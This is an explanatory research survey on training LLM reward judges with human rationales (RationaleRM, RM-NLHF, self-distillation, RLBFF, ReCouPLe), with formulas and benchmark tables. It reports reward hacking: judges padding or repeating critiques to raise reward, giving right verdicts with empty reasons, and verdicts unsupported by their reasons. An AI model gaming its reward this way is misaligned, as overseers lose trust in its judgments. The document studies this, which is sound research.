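*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced RationaleRM, the stricter of the two main methods. OpenAI's GPT-5 first splits the HelpSteer3 rationales into single points. It keeps concrete faults, merges repeated ones, and drops vague remarks and points on which the annotators contradict each other. The judge must list its reasons, most important first, before giving a verdict. Another language model, the matcher, then compares the two lists and scores from 0 to 1 how fully the judge expressed each human point. Each of the judge's reasons can count for only one human point, so a broad remark such as "Response B follows the instructions better" can't count for several.

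One prompt asks for short ads for a product called Tips, about playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a limit of 100. The annotators chose Response B and listed four points: Response A never names the product, uses hashtags and runs over 100 characters, while Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 also chose Response B. But o3-mini matched none of the four points. It praised B's emoji, labels and heading, which promises ads under 100 characters, and never checked the length. The larger o3 matched three points, that A was too long, that A didn't name the product, and that B had dropped "in advance".

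During training, the reward for a list of reasons is its average precision, a measure from research on search engines that favors relevant results near the top:

average precision = (sum of the precision at each rank that holds a match) / (number of human points)

Precision at a given rank is the share of the judge's reasons up to that rank that match a human point. Suppose there are four human points, and the judge's first and third reasons match. Precision is 1 at rank 1 and 2/3 at rank 3. Dividing their sum by the number of human points gives an average precision of (1 + 0.667) / 4 = 0.417. It would be 0.5 if the first two reasons had matched instead, and only 0.16 if the fourth and fifth had. The training program multiplies the average precision by 1 if the verdict is right and by 0 if it is wrong. A judgment like o3-mini's would therefore get a reward of 0, the same as if it had picked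 the wrong response.

A reason that matches none of the reasons people gave lowers the score only if a matching reason comes after it. The judge can therefore add doubtful reasons to the end of its list without lowering its score, and any that match raise it slightly. Wang, Liu and colleagues fix the length of the list, for example at five reasons, when they test a judge, but not when they train one.

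They trained two of Alibaba's open models in the same way with each kind of reward. The scores are percentages:

| Model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict × reasons | 86.7 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Verdict × reasons | 87.1 | 82.0 | 84.6 |

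Most of the gain comes from JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs. The smaller judge got 32 more of them right and the larger one 22 more. The choice of test items would not easily explain gains that large, though two training runs of the same method can also differ by a few points.

The new reward brought gains on mathematics and code, where imitation had done the most harm in the HelpSteer2 experiments. The 14B judge rose from 78.6% to 91.1% on JudgeBench's mathematics pairs and from 85.7% to 90.5% on code. The 30B judge gained 19 points on code (eight of 42 pairs) and nothing on mathematics. Each judgment could run to 12,000 tokens, long enough to trace a program before naming its bug.

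Learning to write reasons against the wrong answers made the text classifiers less accurate, but a similar focus on faults seems to have done no harm in RationaleRM, where the judge compares two responses. RationaleRM instructs GPT-5 to keep only problems and errors, so the judge earned its reward almost entirely for finding faults.

Wang, Liu and colleagues then used the 30B judges for RLHF, training a language model that had a little basic instruction training for 90 steps with each judge. They tested the results on Arena Hard v2, where another language model compares the answers with reference answers. On creative writing, the model scored 41.1% before RLHF, 62.0% after training with the outcome-only judge and 69.1% with the RationaleRM judge. On hard technical prompts, the scores were 12.6%, 19.1% and 21.2%, and the margins of error of the last two overlap. The researchers suspect that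 writing prompts gain more because they often contain small requirements, such as a word limit, that the model can ignore if the judge doesn't check carefully.

When only the reasons were rewarded, the judge learned to list good reasons and then give a verdict that didn't follow from them. This is predictable, because a judge that lists the faults of both responses can score well on its reasons whichever response it picks. Multiplying the score for reasons by the score for the verdict fixes this, but it also gives no reward to a correct verdict whose reasons don't match the ones people gave.

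### How rationales decay under outcome-only training

If the verdict is all that counts, a judge's rationales could stay as they were or improve along with its accuracy. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that they got worse. Their measure, rationale consistency, is the average share of the human points that a judge's reasons recover, with partial credit for partial matches. They used two test sets, one from HelpSteer3 and one of 207 pairs of creative writing with a different group of annotators:

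| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Verdict only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdict × reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

During training, the two judges' verdicts were about equally accurate, so accuracy alone would not have revealed that their reasons had changed. An untrained judge mostly cited evidence, such as where an error occurs. The outcome-only judge drifted toward remarks like "the code has a logical error", with no location, or "Response B is more detailed". Its share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the reward for reasons, that share fell to 0.05%, which is less impressive than it looks because one-sided praise can hardly match a list of faults.

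The likely cause is that outcome-only training gives no credit for checking. Finding the faulty line in a program takes many tokens and often leads to the same verdict as picking the answer that looks more thorough. Both approaches then earn the same reward, so training does nothing to preserve careful checking.

The rise from 25.1% to 37.2% on HelpSteer3 probably overstates what the judge learned. RationaleRM trains on all the HelpSteer3 rationales, and Wang, Liu and colleagues sampled the test pairs from HelpSteer3 without naming a split, so the judge may have seen some of them in training. The creative-writing pairs don't have this problem. On those, the judge rewarded for reasons scored only 1.4 points above the untrained model, which is close to nothing on 207 pairs, but 8.5 points above the outcome-only judge. The reward seems mainly to have kept the judge from getting worse on unfamiliar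 material, as the outcome-only judge did.

The best of the 19 current models tested recovered about 40% of the points made by human annotators on HelpSteer3. Whether that is low depends on how many of the same points another careful annotator would recover. Each list of human points combines remarks from several people, so a single person might not do much better.

This decay does not always happen. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured spurious correctness, the share of right verdicts whose rationale misses the main point of a reference rationale. For a 14B judge, outcome-only training raised this share from 40.0% to 46.9% on HelpSteer3 and by about nine points on two other benchmarks. For an 8B judge, the same training lowered it from 45.8% to 44.6% on HelpSteer3 and raised it by only one or two points on the others.

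Wang, Liu and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term normally refers to a model that has its own aims and behaves well during training so that its developers won't change it. These experiments measure spurious correctness, which doesn't require hidden aims, and they don't test for such aims. When o3-mini praised the emoji, it gave a poor reason openly, and there is no sign that it was hiding a different goal.

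### RM-NLHF, a bonus for similar critiques

A month earlier, a separate group had introduced a more lenient method, reward modeling from natural language human feedback (RM-NLHF). It compares the judge's critique with the human one as a whole and adds a bonus to the usual reward:

reward = 1 + λ × process, if the verdict is right
reward = 0, if the verdict is wrong

Here, process is 1 if the two critiques are similar enough and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the size of the bonus. Output in an invalid format gets a reward of −1.

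When all the verdicts are right, the size of the bonus λ makes no difference. If two of four critiques are similar to the human ones, the rewards are 1 + λ, 1 + λ, 1 and 1, and normalizing them gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1 for any positive λ. When a group mixes right and wrong verdicts, the size matters, and so does whether the bonus is added or multiplied. For example, a group might have one right verdict with the human reasons, two right verdicts with other reasons, and one wrong verdict. RM-NLHF adds the bonus, so with λ at 1 the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. RationaleRM multiplies, so if a fully matched rationale earns 1 and an unmatched one earns 0, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. RationaleRM therefore discourages a right verdict with other reasons as strongly as a wrong verdict,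 while RM-NLHF in this case neither encourages nor discourages it. If annotators often omit good reasons, RM-NLHF's rule should be safer.

RM-NLHF measures similarity by F1, which combines the share of the judge's points that match the human ones and the share of the human points that the judge covers. Suppose the human critique has three points and the judge makes five, two of which match. The shares are 2/5 and 2/3, so F1 is 0.5 and the judge misses the bonus, which requires more than 0.5. If the judge leaves out one of its unmatched points, the shares are 2/4 and 2/3, F1 rises to 0.57, and it gets the bonus.

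They had first rewarded the judge only for how many human points it covered. The judge learned to make a great many points, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. F1 discourages this, but after long training the judge began repeating the same critique, and its reward for reasons rose while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then instructed the matching model to check for repetition before scoring. RationaleRM's average precision does not fully discourage long lists either, although its developers report no such problem.

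They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its 32B version on 164,062 preference pairs and tested them on seven benchmarks. They also trained an otherwise identical 7B judge without the bonus. They report that the 7B judge averaged 64.8% with the bonus and 61.6% without it, a gain of 3.2 points. But the seven benchmark scores for the 7B judge with the bonus average 63.4%, so the actual gain is about 1.9 points. The reported 32B average of 73.0% does match its benchmark scores.

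The smaller gain still looks real, since all seven scores rose, by between 0.4 points on LitBench and 3.2 on RewardBench 2. The correction weakens two other conclusions more. Giving the bonus even when the verdict is wrong lowered the average score by about 0.6 points instead of 2.0. The researchers had also concluded that learning what a good critique looks like from HelpSteer3 alone was better than adding labels from other datasets, but the corrected difference is 0.1 points. At 32B there was no version without the bonus, so the nearest comparison is with RM-R1, which started from the same model but used other training data and averaged 70.4%.

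Tests of the judges in use gave larger differences. In one, the 7B judge had to pick the best of eight programs that another model had written for each problem in HumanEval+, a set of coding tasks. A program picked at random was correct 77.1% of the time. The outcome-only judge did slightly worse than that, at 75.0%, while the judge with the bonus reached 86.0%. On mathematics, the gap between the two judges was smaller, 67.6% to 66.0%.

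Another test checked whether the critiques themselves were useful. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a new answer from the two best answers and was told to make only the changes the judge's critiques called for. 87.2% of the programs were correct with critiques from the judge that had the bonus, and 82.3% with critiques from the outcome-only judge. The RM-NLHF judge selected the two answers in both cases, so the difference should come from the critiques.

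The judge with the bonus also used a wider vocabulary in its critiques. On HelpSteer3, it used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the outcome-only judge. It relied more on "incorrect", "unusable" and "unrelated", while the outcome-only judge relied more on "comprehensive", "clear" and "helpful". This fits the decay that Wang, Liu and colleagues observed using different models and a different measure.

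In an RLHF test, the RM-NLHF researchers trained a 7B language model for 100 steps with each judge and had four other models compare the answers. The model trained with the bonus judge won 52.3% of comparisons and lost 39.4%. Its answers were also shorter, so length doesn't explain its success. The margin depended heavily on which model did the comparing, at 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro and under 6 with Kimi K2.5.

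### Pairs without a human rationale

Most preference data include only labels. Of the RM-NLHF training pairs, 36,255 came from HelpSteer3 with human critiques, and the other 128,000 or so had none. The simplest plan gives the bonus where a human critique exists and uses outcome-only rewards elsewhere.

That plan failed when the researchers split HelpSteer3 in half and gave the bonus on only one half. The resulting judge did worse than one trained with outcome-only rewards on both halves. They blame conflicting signals, since a vague rationale with a right verdict gets a lower reward than better rationales in the half with the bonus, but the same reward as them in the other half. Conflicting signals would explain a result between those of the two pure methods, but not one below both. Differences in the size of the rewards can't be the whole explanation either, because GRPO compares judgments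 only with others of the same pair. Whatever the cause, a developer with a small set of human rationales can't count on benefiting from simply adding them to a larger set of labels.

Their remedy is a second model, called MetaRM, that predicts the reward a critique would have earned if a human critique had been available. It is a copy of the judge in which a layer that outputs a single number replaces the final layer. It first learns from eight sampled judgments of each HelpSteer3 pair, for which the matching model can compute the true reward. During the judge's training, each step then runs in this order:

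1. The judge produces several judgments of each pair in the batch.
2. For pairs with human critiques, the matching model computes the rewards.
3. MetaRM trains on those rewards.
4. MetaRM predicts the bonus for the remaining pairs. A wrong verdict still earns 0, and a right one at least 1.
5. The judge trains on all the rewards together.

The third step matters because the judge's writing changes as it learns. When the researchers froze MetaRM after its first training, its predictions became steadily less accurate. With an updated MetaRM, a judge that had human critiques for half its pairs did about as well as one that had them for all. In a comparison with two starting models, the Qwen-based judge averaged 53.5% over the seven benchmarks without MetaRM, 54.9% with a frozen one and 55.5% with an updated one. The Llama-based judge averaged 61.7%, 62.7% and 63.6% under the same three conditions.

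They also tried using MetaRM's prediction as the entire reward on the pairs without critiques, with no credit for the verdict. The Qwen-based judge did marginally better this way, at 55.8%. The Llama-based one fell to 61.4%, and its score on RewardBench 2 dropped from 52.0% to 35.6%. Together with RationaleRM's failure when only reasons were rewarded, this suggests that a reward for reasons needs to be combined with one for the verdict, even if some models manage without it.

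Running the matching model alongside the judge made each training step take 26% longer for the 7B judge and 17% longer for the 32B judge.

MetaRM's success also leaves open what the judge learns from people. For over three quarters of the pairs, nobody had written a reason, so MetaRM could only estimate whether a critique looked like one that people would agree with. It may have learned which faults matter to annotators, or something simpler, such as that specific criticism is usually better than general praise. A useful control would reward any concrete criticism that proves correct when checked, whether or not an annotator made it. If that worked equally well, the human reasons would matter mostly as examples of careful writing.

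### When a good reason matches nothing

Both methods use the human reasons as the standard, though HelpSteer3's annotators wrote only a sentence or two each. A judge gets no credit for finding a real fault that nobody mentioned.

A case from Wang, Liu and colleagues shows how this happens. A user insists that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized him. Thatcher's ministers included Geoffrey Howe and Douglas Hurd, and one annotator pointed out that Hurd's first name was Douglas. GPT-5 dropped this remark from the list of human points because it didn't criticize either response. When GPT-5 later judged the pair, its second reason was that Response A turned to Howe without considering Douglas Hurd. That reason no longer had a human point to match. GPT-5's first, third and fourth reasons matched all three points on the list, so it scored 100% on rationale consistency.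 In training, the same reasons would have received an average precision of 0.81. Without the reason about Hurd, the average precision would have been 1.

A rationale can resemble the reference and still rest on unsupported claims, as Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Judging the Justification*. A matcher can also miss a shared point because the wording differs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a model that failed a coding agent because the agent's explanation lacked an expected phrase, although a defect can have several valid descriptions.

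Wang, Liu and colleagues checked their matcher by scoring several judges with both a Qwen model and DeepSeek-R1. The scores were almost identical (R² = 0.983). This is good evidence that the choice of matcher doesn't change which judge looks best, but each score is an average over many pairs, so the agreement is only weak evidence about single matches. The two matchers could also agree because they make the same mistakes. During training, RationaleRM uses a Qwen matcher to reward Qwen judges, which may give credit for phrasing that the two models share. The consistency scores after training came from DeepSeek-R1, so shared phrasing can't easily explain them.

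Rates of spurious correctness vary much more between studies. Lai and colleagues report a rate of 12.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, while its rate in the RM-NLHF experiments was 26.1%. Lai and colleagues checked whether a rationale captured the main reason in a reference that a model had compiled from the human judgments, whereas the RM-NLHF experiments compared lists of points. A rate is therefore useful for comparing judges within one study, but not for describing a judge independently of the study.

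### One dataset, with duplicate rows

RationaleRM and RM-NLHF both find that rewarding a judge for reaching human reasons helps, but their evidence isn't fully independent because both take those reasons from HelpSteer3, as do Li and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has shown the same benefit with reasons from another large group of annotators.

In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared RationaleRM's 30B judge with other judges, using its published scores because it was still unreleased. They also trained their own outcome-only judge on HelpSteer3, starting from an instruction-tuned version of the same 30B model. This judge scored 85.8% on RM-Bench, compared with 84.9% for RationaleRM's outcome-only baseline and 87.1% for RationaleRM itself. On the benchmark's chat pairs, it scored 74.1%, compared with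 68.7% for RationaleRM's baseline and 74.9% for RationaleRM. These results suggest that a better-tuned baseline would close part of the gap on RM-Bench, but they don't refute the original comparison because the starting model, prompt and training details differ. Hong, Yu and colleagues did not test JudgeBench, where the gap was larger.

Hong and colleagues found a more basic problem in the data, which contained many duplicate rows. They removed ties and non-English items, then looked for rows with exactly the same conversation and responses. About 35% of the remaining rows were copies of another row in the same split. After they removed those copies, about 918 of roughly 1,553 validation rows (about 59%) also appeared in the training set. A judge trained on the original data may therefore have memorized the labels for these rows, or the reasons if it was trained on them.

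Any result on HelpSteer3's own validation set could be too high for this reason. These results include the HelpSteer3 scores and rates of spurious correctness in the RM-NLHF comparison, the test of how accurate MetaRM remained, Lai and colleagues' figures for HelpSteer3, and the small gains on held-out items that Li and colleagues saw after imitation training. RationaleRM's consistency score of 37.2% could also be too high for this reason, in addition to the doubt about its split. A judge rewarded for reasons has more to memorize about each repeated pair than one rewarded for verdicts, so the duplicates could favor it even if both trained on the same rows.

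The duplicates can't have leaked answers into RM-Bench, JudgeBench, Arena Hard v2 or the creative-writing pairs, because those come from other sources, and RationaleRM's main results are on those four. RM-NLHF's gain also remains when HelpSteer3 is left out of the average. Over the other six benchmarks, its 7B judge averages 61.7% with the bonus and 60.0% without it.

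## Can rationales work as hints, criteria or constraints instead?

A judge rewarded for reaching the annotators' reasons gets no credit for finding a real fault that the annotators left out. Other methods avoid this problem because they don't require the judge to copy or match the rationale. They use it as a hint to a second copy of the judge, a source of yes-or-no criteria, or a constraint on what may influence a score.

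### A teacher that has read the rationale

Hong and colleagues used one model as both student and teacher. The student reads a prompt and two responses and writes a judgment. The teacher gets the same input plus the human rationale and, at each position in the student's judgment, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. This is self-distillation, and the rationale is called privileged information because only the teacher receives it. The teacher's parameters slowly follow the student's, so the two differ mainly in their input.

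The loss at one position is

Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v, q(v) is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the two agree. The full loss is the average over all positions in the judgment.

Suppose the student is about to generate its main criterion and assigns a probability of 60% to "completeness" and 40% to "accuracy". The teacher's input states that one response gives the wrong year for a treaty, so the teacher assigns them 10% and 90%. The loss at this position is 0.75. If training moves the student to 30% and 70%, the loss falls to 0.15.

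This loss doesn't include the preference label, so the student learns which response people preferred only through the teacher, whose rationale usually states or implies it. Unlike outcome-only training, distillation gives the student a separate signal for each token. A single reward for a wrong verdict is the same whether the judge chose the wrong criterion or applied the right one carelessly, whereas the distillation loss is large at the word where the choice goes wrong. In 102 judgments that Hong and colleagues analyzed, the names of criteria made up 0.4% of the tokens but 11.1% of the loss.

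### Why ignoring most positions helps

The rationale can make the teacher either more or less certain than the student. Hong and colleagues measure this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many options and low when it concentrates on one:

entropy shift = student's entropy − teacher's entropy

If the student gives 25% to each of four criteria, its entropy is 1.39. If the teacher gives 97% to one and 1% to each of the others, its entropy is 0.17. The shift is the student's entropy minus the teacher's, here +1.22, and Hong and colleagues call a shift like this sharpening. In one judgment of an explanation of some TypeScript code, the student spread its probability over several criteria, while the teacher gave 97% to "Correctness". The human rationale contained the words "correctly includes".

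In the opposite case, spreading, the shift is negative. In one judgment of a story, the student assigned 83% probability to "Originality", but the rationale was about factually verifiable details. The teacher divided its probability among alternatives including "Correctness", "Error" and "Fidelity".

Plain self-distillation trains on every position. The masked version ranks the positions in each judgment by entropy shift, drops the 70% with the highest values and averages the loss over the rest. Most of the dropped positions have a shift near zero and contribute little to the loss, so masking mainly removes sharpening and keeps spreading.

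Hong and colleagues think that sharpening teaches the student to memorize one way to express a criterion, while spreading teaches it the range of criteria that would fit. Two results support this view. For the larger of their two judges, keeping the 30% of positions with the lowest shifts gave an average accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the 30% with the highest shifts and 79.6% for a random 30%. Judges trained with the mask also used a wider range of criteria than those trained without it.

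Another possible explanation is that sharpening teaches the student confidence it can't justify. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) showed a 7B model the full solutions to mathematics problems. Its answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and words such as "wait" and "maybe" fell from 183 per answer to 9. Fine-tuning the model on 800 of these short, correct answers lowered its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 54.8% to 20.2%, while training on 800 correct answers written without seeing the solutions lowered it only to 51.0%. A student that can't see the solution has to express uncertainty to catch its mistakes. The teacher is more certain than the student in sharpening positions, so the mask may help by preserving some of the student's uncertainty. Hong and colleagues did not test this.

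### Subjective and objective tasks

Hong and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, on the HelpSteer3 data after removing the duplicates. They call a task objective if the decisive criterion is obvious, as correctness is in mathematics, so that the verdict depends on how carefully the judge applies it. A task is subjective if the judge must also decide which criteria matter and how much. For the 30B judge, the accuracies were:

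| Test | Outcome-only | Plain distillation | Masked distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Chat | 74.07 | 76.74 | 80.53 |
| RewardBench 2 Factuality | 71.79 | 78.53 | 79.16 |
| RewardBench 2 Focus | 80.00 | 86.26 | 85.66 |
| RM-Bench Code | 79.68 | 76.56 | 80.07 |
| RM-Bench Math | 95.59 | 94.45 | 95.63 |
| RewardBench 2 Math | 87.43 | 81.42 | 84.15 |
| RewardBench 2 Safety | 92.44 | 87.33 | 88.44 |
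| Total average, all categories | 80.31 | 80.17 | 82.50 |

Plain distillation helped with the subjective tasks in the first three rows, hurt on mathematics and code, and made no difference overall. Masking recovered the losses on RM-Bench but only about half of the loss on RewardBench 2 Math. That category has 183 items, so the judge got 11 fewer right after plain distillation. The 4B judge got only one fewer right, and its total average rose from 76.1% to 77.7% with plain distillation and to 79.0% with masking. The harm to mathematics is therefore less certain than the gain on chat and factuality.

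Hong and colleagues describe a gain of 2 to 9 points on subjective tasks, but the 30B judge also lost 4 to 5 points on RewardBench 2 Safety, which they place in neither of their two groups. They count factuality as subjective because the judge has to put true claims ahead of persuasive writing. But whether a claim is true isn't a matter of taste, so it seems more useful to group tasks by whether the judge could easily apply the wrong criterion.

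RationaleRM made large gains in mathematics by rewarding its judge for reaching the same reasons as humans, so human reasons aren't bad for mathematics in general. The judge had to find an error itself to earn that reward. In self-distillation, the teacher may already read in the rationale that the final answer is wrong, so it can assign a high probability to "incorrect" without checking the calculation. The student then learns to write "incorrect" without checking, much like a judge that imitates human rationales.

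The 2.3-point gain from masking is probably somewhat too high. Hong and colleagues compared masks of 0%, 30%, 50% and 70% on the same two benchmarks they used for their main results, and they report no separate validation test for choosing the mask. The 30B judge averaged 80.2%, 80.6%, 80.7% and 82.5% respectively, so almost all of the gain came from raising the mask from 50% to 70%. The 70% mask was also best for the 4B judge, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but they seem to have trained each version only once.

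They also tested whether the judges choose better writing. For each creative-writing prompt in Arena Hard v2, another model wrote eight responses, and each judge picked a winner through three knockout rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 then compared the winner with a reference response. The outcome-only judge's winners beat the reference 55.6% of the time, compared with 61.2% for plain distillation and 63.2% for masking, so most of the improvement came from distillation. A tournament can't show whether a language model trained with the judge in RLHF would learn to exploit the judge's faults.

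### Does it matter what the hint says?

To test whether the teacher uses the content of the rationale, Hong and colleagues replaced it with a rationale from another example. With each rationale, they measured how similar the criterion names favored by the teacher were to the decisive criteria in the original rationale, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.713 with the right rationale and 0.647 with the wrong one at sharpening positions, and 0.646 and 0.610 at spreading positions. Chance would not easily explain either difference, so the content influences the teacher.

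However, this analysis covers only the teacher's predictions. Hong and colleagues did not train a student with mismatched rationales, or with a teacher that saw only the words "Response A is better". The second control matters more, because the student might be learning from the label that the rationale reveals rather than from the reason it gives.

Work on mathematics shows why such controls are necessary. Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, used worked solutions as hints. They got their largest gains when the teacher ran in the model's thinking mode, meant for long reasoning, and the student ran in its ordinary mode. In that setup, teachers that saw only the problem trained better students than teachers that also saw the solution, by 15.2 points for a 4B model and 8.6 for an 8B one, so the gain came from the thinking mode. Hong and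 colleagues' teacher and student run in the same mode, so this explanation doesn't apply to them. But irrelevant hints can also help. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), a teacher that saw an unrelated problem with its solution trained better students than one that saw only the right answer.

Longer hints are not necessarily better. Hong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 write a rubric for every training pair, on average 7.7 times as long as the human rationale, and trained the 4B judge with these rubrics instead. With masking, the judge averaged 77.7% with rubrics and 79.0% with rationales. Without masking, it averaged 75.6% with rubrics and 77.7% with rationales. Almost all of the gap came from RewardBench 2. Hong and colleagues suggest that the rubrics added criteria that had little to do with the preference, whereas the annotators wrote down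 only what decided it. The prompts for the two versions also ended with different instructions, which may account for part of the difference.

Hints can also be general. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained separate teachers for mathematics, code and safety, then gave each one a set of criteria for its whole domain, such as checking every derivation or looking for both harmful help and excessive refusal. Adding the criteria raised the student's average accuracy by 1.7 points. Accuracy improved in all three domains, most in safety and least in mathematics, and the average judgment grew from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens. General criteria can't reveal which response won, so the teacher still has to check the responses. This fits the idea that hints hurt performance in mathematics when they reveal the outcome, although the two experiments used different models and data.

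### Turning written feedback into yes-or-no criteria

In *RLBFF* (reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback), Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extract the criteria from human feedback before training starts. The feedback comes from a companion dataset to HelpSteer3-Preference, in which up to three people critiqued each response, usually in 50 to 250 words. The critiques assess one response at a time, so they are not rationales for a preference, but they give the same kinds of reasons.

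In one example, an annotator calls a response to a coding question mostly helpful because it fixes the bug and provides the full corrected code, but says it could have had an inline comment on line 5, where the code now uses "<" in place of "<=". A language model, DeepSeek-V3, turns this criticism into the principle "includes inline comments" with the answer "no", and turns praise into principles with the answer "yes". It must also quote the part of the critique that supports each principle.

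Wang and colleagues then filter the results:

1. They drop principles whose quoted evidence doesn't appear in the critique, which removes 2.2%.
2. They drop "helpfulness", because it is an overall rating and not a specific criterion.
3. They drop the 13.8% of principles that the response only partially meets, since annotators may mean very different things by "partially".
4. They keep a principle only if each of the other annotators of that response wrote something that yields a similar one. A second model measures similarity of meaning, so "accuracy" can match "correctness", and the score must exceed 0.8.

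The requirement for agreement removes by far the most principles. The total falls from about 1.2 million to 100,000, or to 33,000 when the three annotators' versions are counted as one. Three volunteers checked a sample of 126 against the original critiques, and a majority of them agreed with the extracted principle and answer in 88.9% of cases.

A scalar judge learns from these to answer "Yes" or "No" when it gets a prompt, a response and a principle. Its score is

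ln P(Yes) − ln P(No)

so a 90% probability of "Yes" gives 2.2 and a 60% probability gives 0.4. Unlike the scores of a Bradley-Terry model, these have a meaning of their own: a positive score means that the response probably meets the principle.

Somebody has to choose a principle for every test item, and the results depend heavily on that choice. Wang and colleagues compared several versions of a judge based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct:

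| Training and testing | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Preference labels only (Bradley-Terry) | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| "Helpfulness" as the only principle | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Many principles in training, "accuracy of information" for every test item | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Many principles in training, one chosen for each kind of test item | 83.6 | 76.3 |

The last row shows the main result, gains of 5.1 and 7.4 points over ordinary preference training. With a single principle for all test items, the gains fall to 3.4 and 2.0 points. Some of the chosen principles are odd. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, Wang and colleagues used "ethical compliance", which has little to do with whether an answer is correct. They don't explain how they chose it. If they tried several principles on the benchmark and kept the best, the scores in the last row are too high. They also compared similarity thresholds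 of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on these benchmarks, and 0.8 did best on both. With an 8B model, the advantage over preference labels was only about one point on each benchmark.

The pattern across tasks is similar to the one in self-distillation. On RM-Bench, principles raised accuracy on chat from 73.6% to 85.3%, but lowered it slightly on mathematics, from 82.7% to 81.9%. They helped most on the benchmark's hard pairs, where the worse response has the more impressive style, raising accuracy from 64.2% to 80.5%. On the easy pairs, accuracy fell from 89.2% to 85.5%. A judge that relies on style would do well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones, so the principles appear to have made the judge rely less on style.

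Wang and colleagues then used principles in RLHF. Training Qwen3-32B with a generative judge that reasons about one principle before answering "Yes" or "No" raised the model's score on Arena Hard v2 from 44.0% to 55.6%. Training with the Bradley-Terry judge raised it only to 47.5%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the principles, because the Bradley-Terry judge does no written reasoning.

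### Tying a robot's reward to the stated reason

A criterion specifies what the judge should look at, but doesn't stop other features from affecting the score. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) presents ReCouPLe, a method developed for robots that restricts the influence of those other features. In the paper's example, a robot arm has to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one blue, and the person prefers the large one. A reward model can fit all the labels by learning "prefer red". The person's reason, that the box is larger, would rule this out if the model could use it.

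ReCouPLe uses the geometry of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text or a recording. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns a recording of the robot's movements into a vector φ. Only the encoder changes during training.
2. A fixed language model turns the task description into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ.
3. The reward is φ · θ, the sum of the products of matching entries.
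4. A projection splits φ into a part along the reason, φ₁ = (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) ψ, and the remainder, φ₂ = φ − φ₁, which is at right angles to the reason.
5. The reward splits in the same way, into φ₁ · θ, which the reason explains, and φ₂ · θ, which it doesn't.

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, ψ points along the first, and θ is (0.8, 0.6). The encoder gives (1, 3) for picking up the large red box and (1, 1) for picking up the small blue one. The rewards are then 2.6 and 1.4, in the right order, so the loss in ordinary preference training would be fairly low. But the gap of 1.2 comes entirely from the second entry, which has nothing to do with the stated reason.

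ReCouPLe applies the Bradley-Terry formula only to the part along the reason. The gap there is zero, so the model gives the person's choice a probability of only 50%, and the loss is 0.69. The stricter version of ReCouPLe adds a penalty for the squared gap in the remainder, here 1.44. If the encoder learns to output (3, 1) and (1, 1) instead, the gap along the reason becomes 1.6, the loss falls to 0.18 and the penalty falls to zero. A looser version requires only that the reason explain more of the gap than the remainder does. In both versions, a further term keeps the part along the reason from accounting for the whole reward.

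The projection alone can't make the first entry represent size. If red and large always went together, the encoder could put color there and fit the data equally well. Similarly, rationales in Hase and Bansal's artificial task couldn't steer the model when the two competing comparisons always agreed in training. Using the same reason in several tasks helps the encoder identify size. In the simulated training data, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it in a bin. The reason was "the cube is larger" in both, so size is the simplest feature that fits both tasks.

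Hwang and colleagues then swapped the colors and measured how often each reward model preferred the right recording:

| Training | Pick up | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, one task at a time | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Labels, both tasks | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Labels, with a separate loss for the reason | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser version | 63.3% | 80.7% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82.0% | 94.0% |

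The abstract's claim of up to 1.5 times the baselines' accuracy under such a shift matches the rise from 54% to 82%. Compared with the model trained on labels from both tasks, accuracy is about 1.4 times as high. When Hwang and colleagues trained on four tasks, the stricter version of ReCouPLe did better than labels alone at picking up the cube (77.3% versus 70.7%) but worse at pulling it (86.0% versus 90.7%). The gains were larger with camera images as input. After training on two tasks with images, the label-only model preferred the right recording in the pick-up task only 16.7% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the stricter ReCouPLe.

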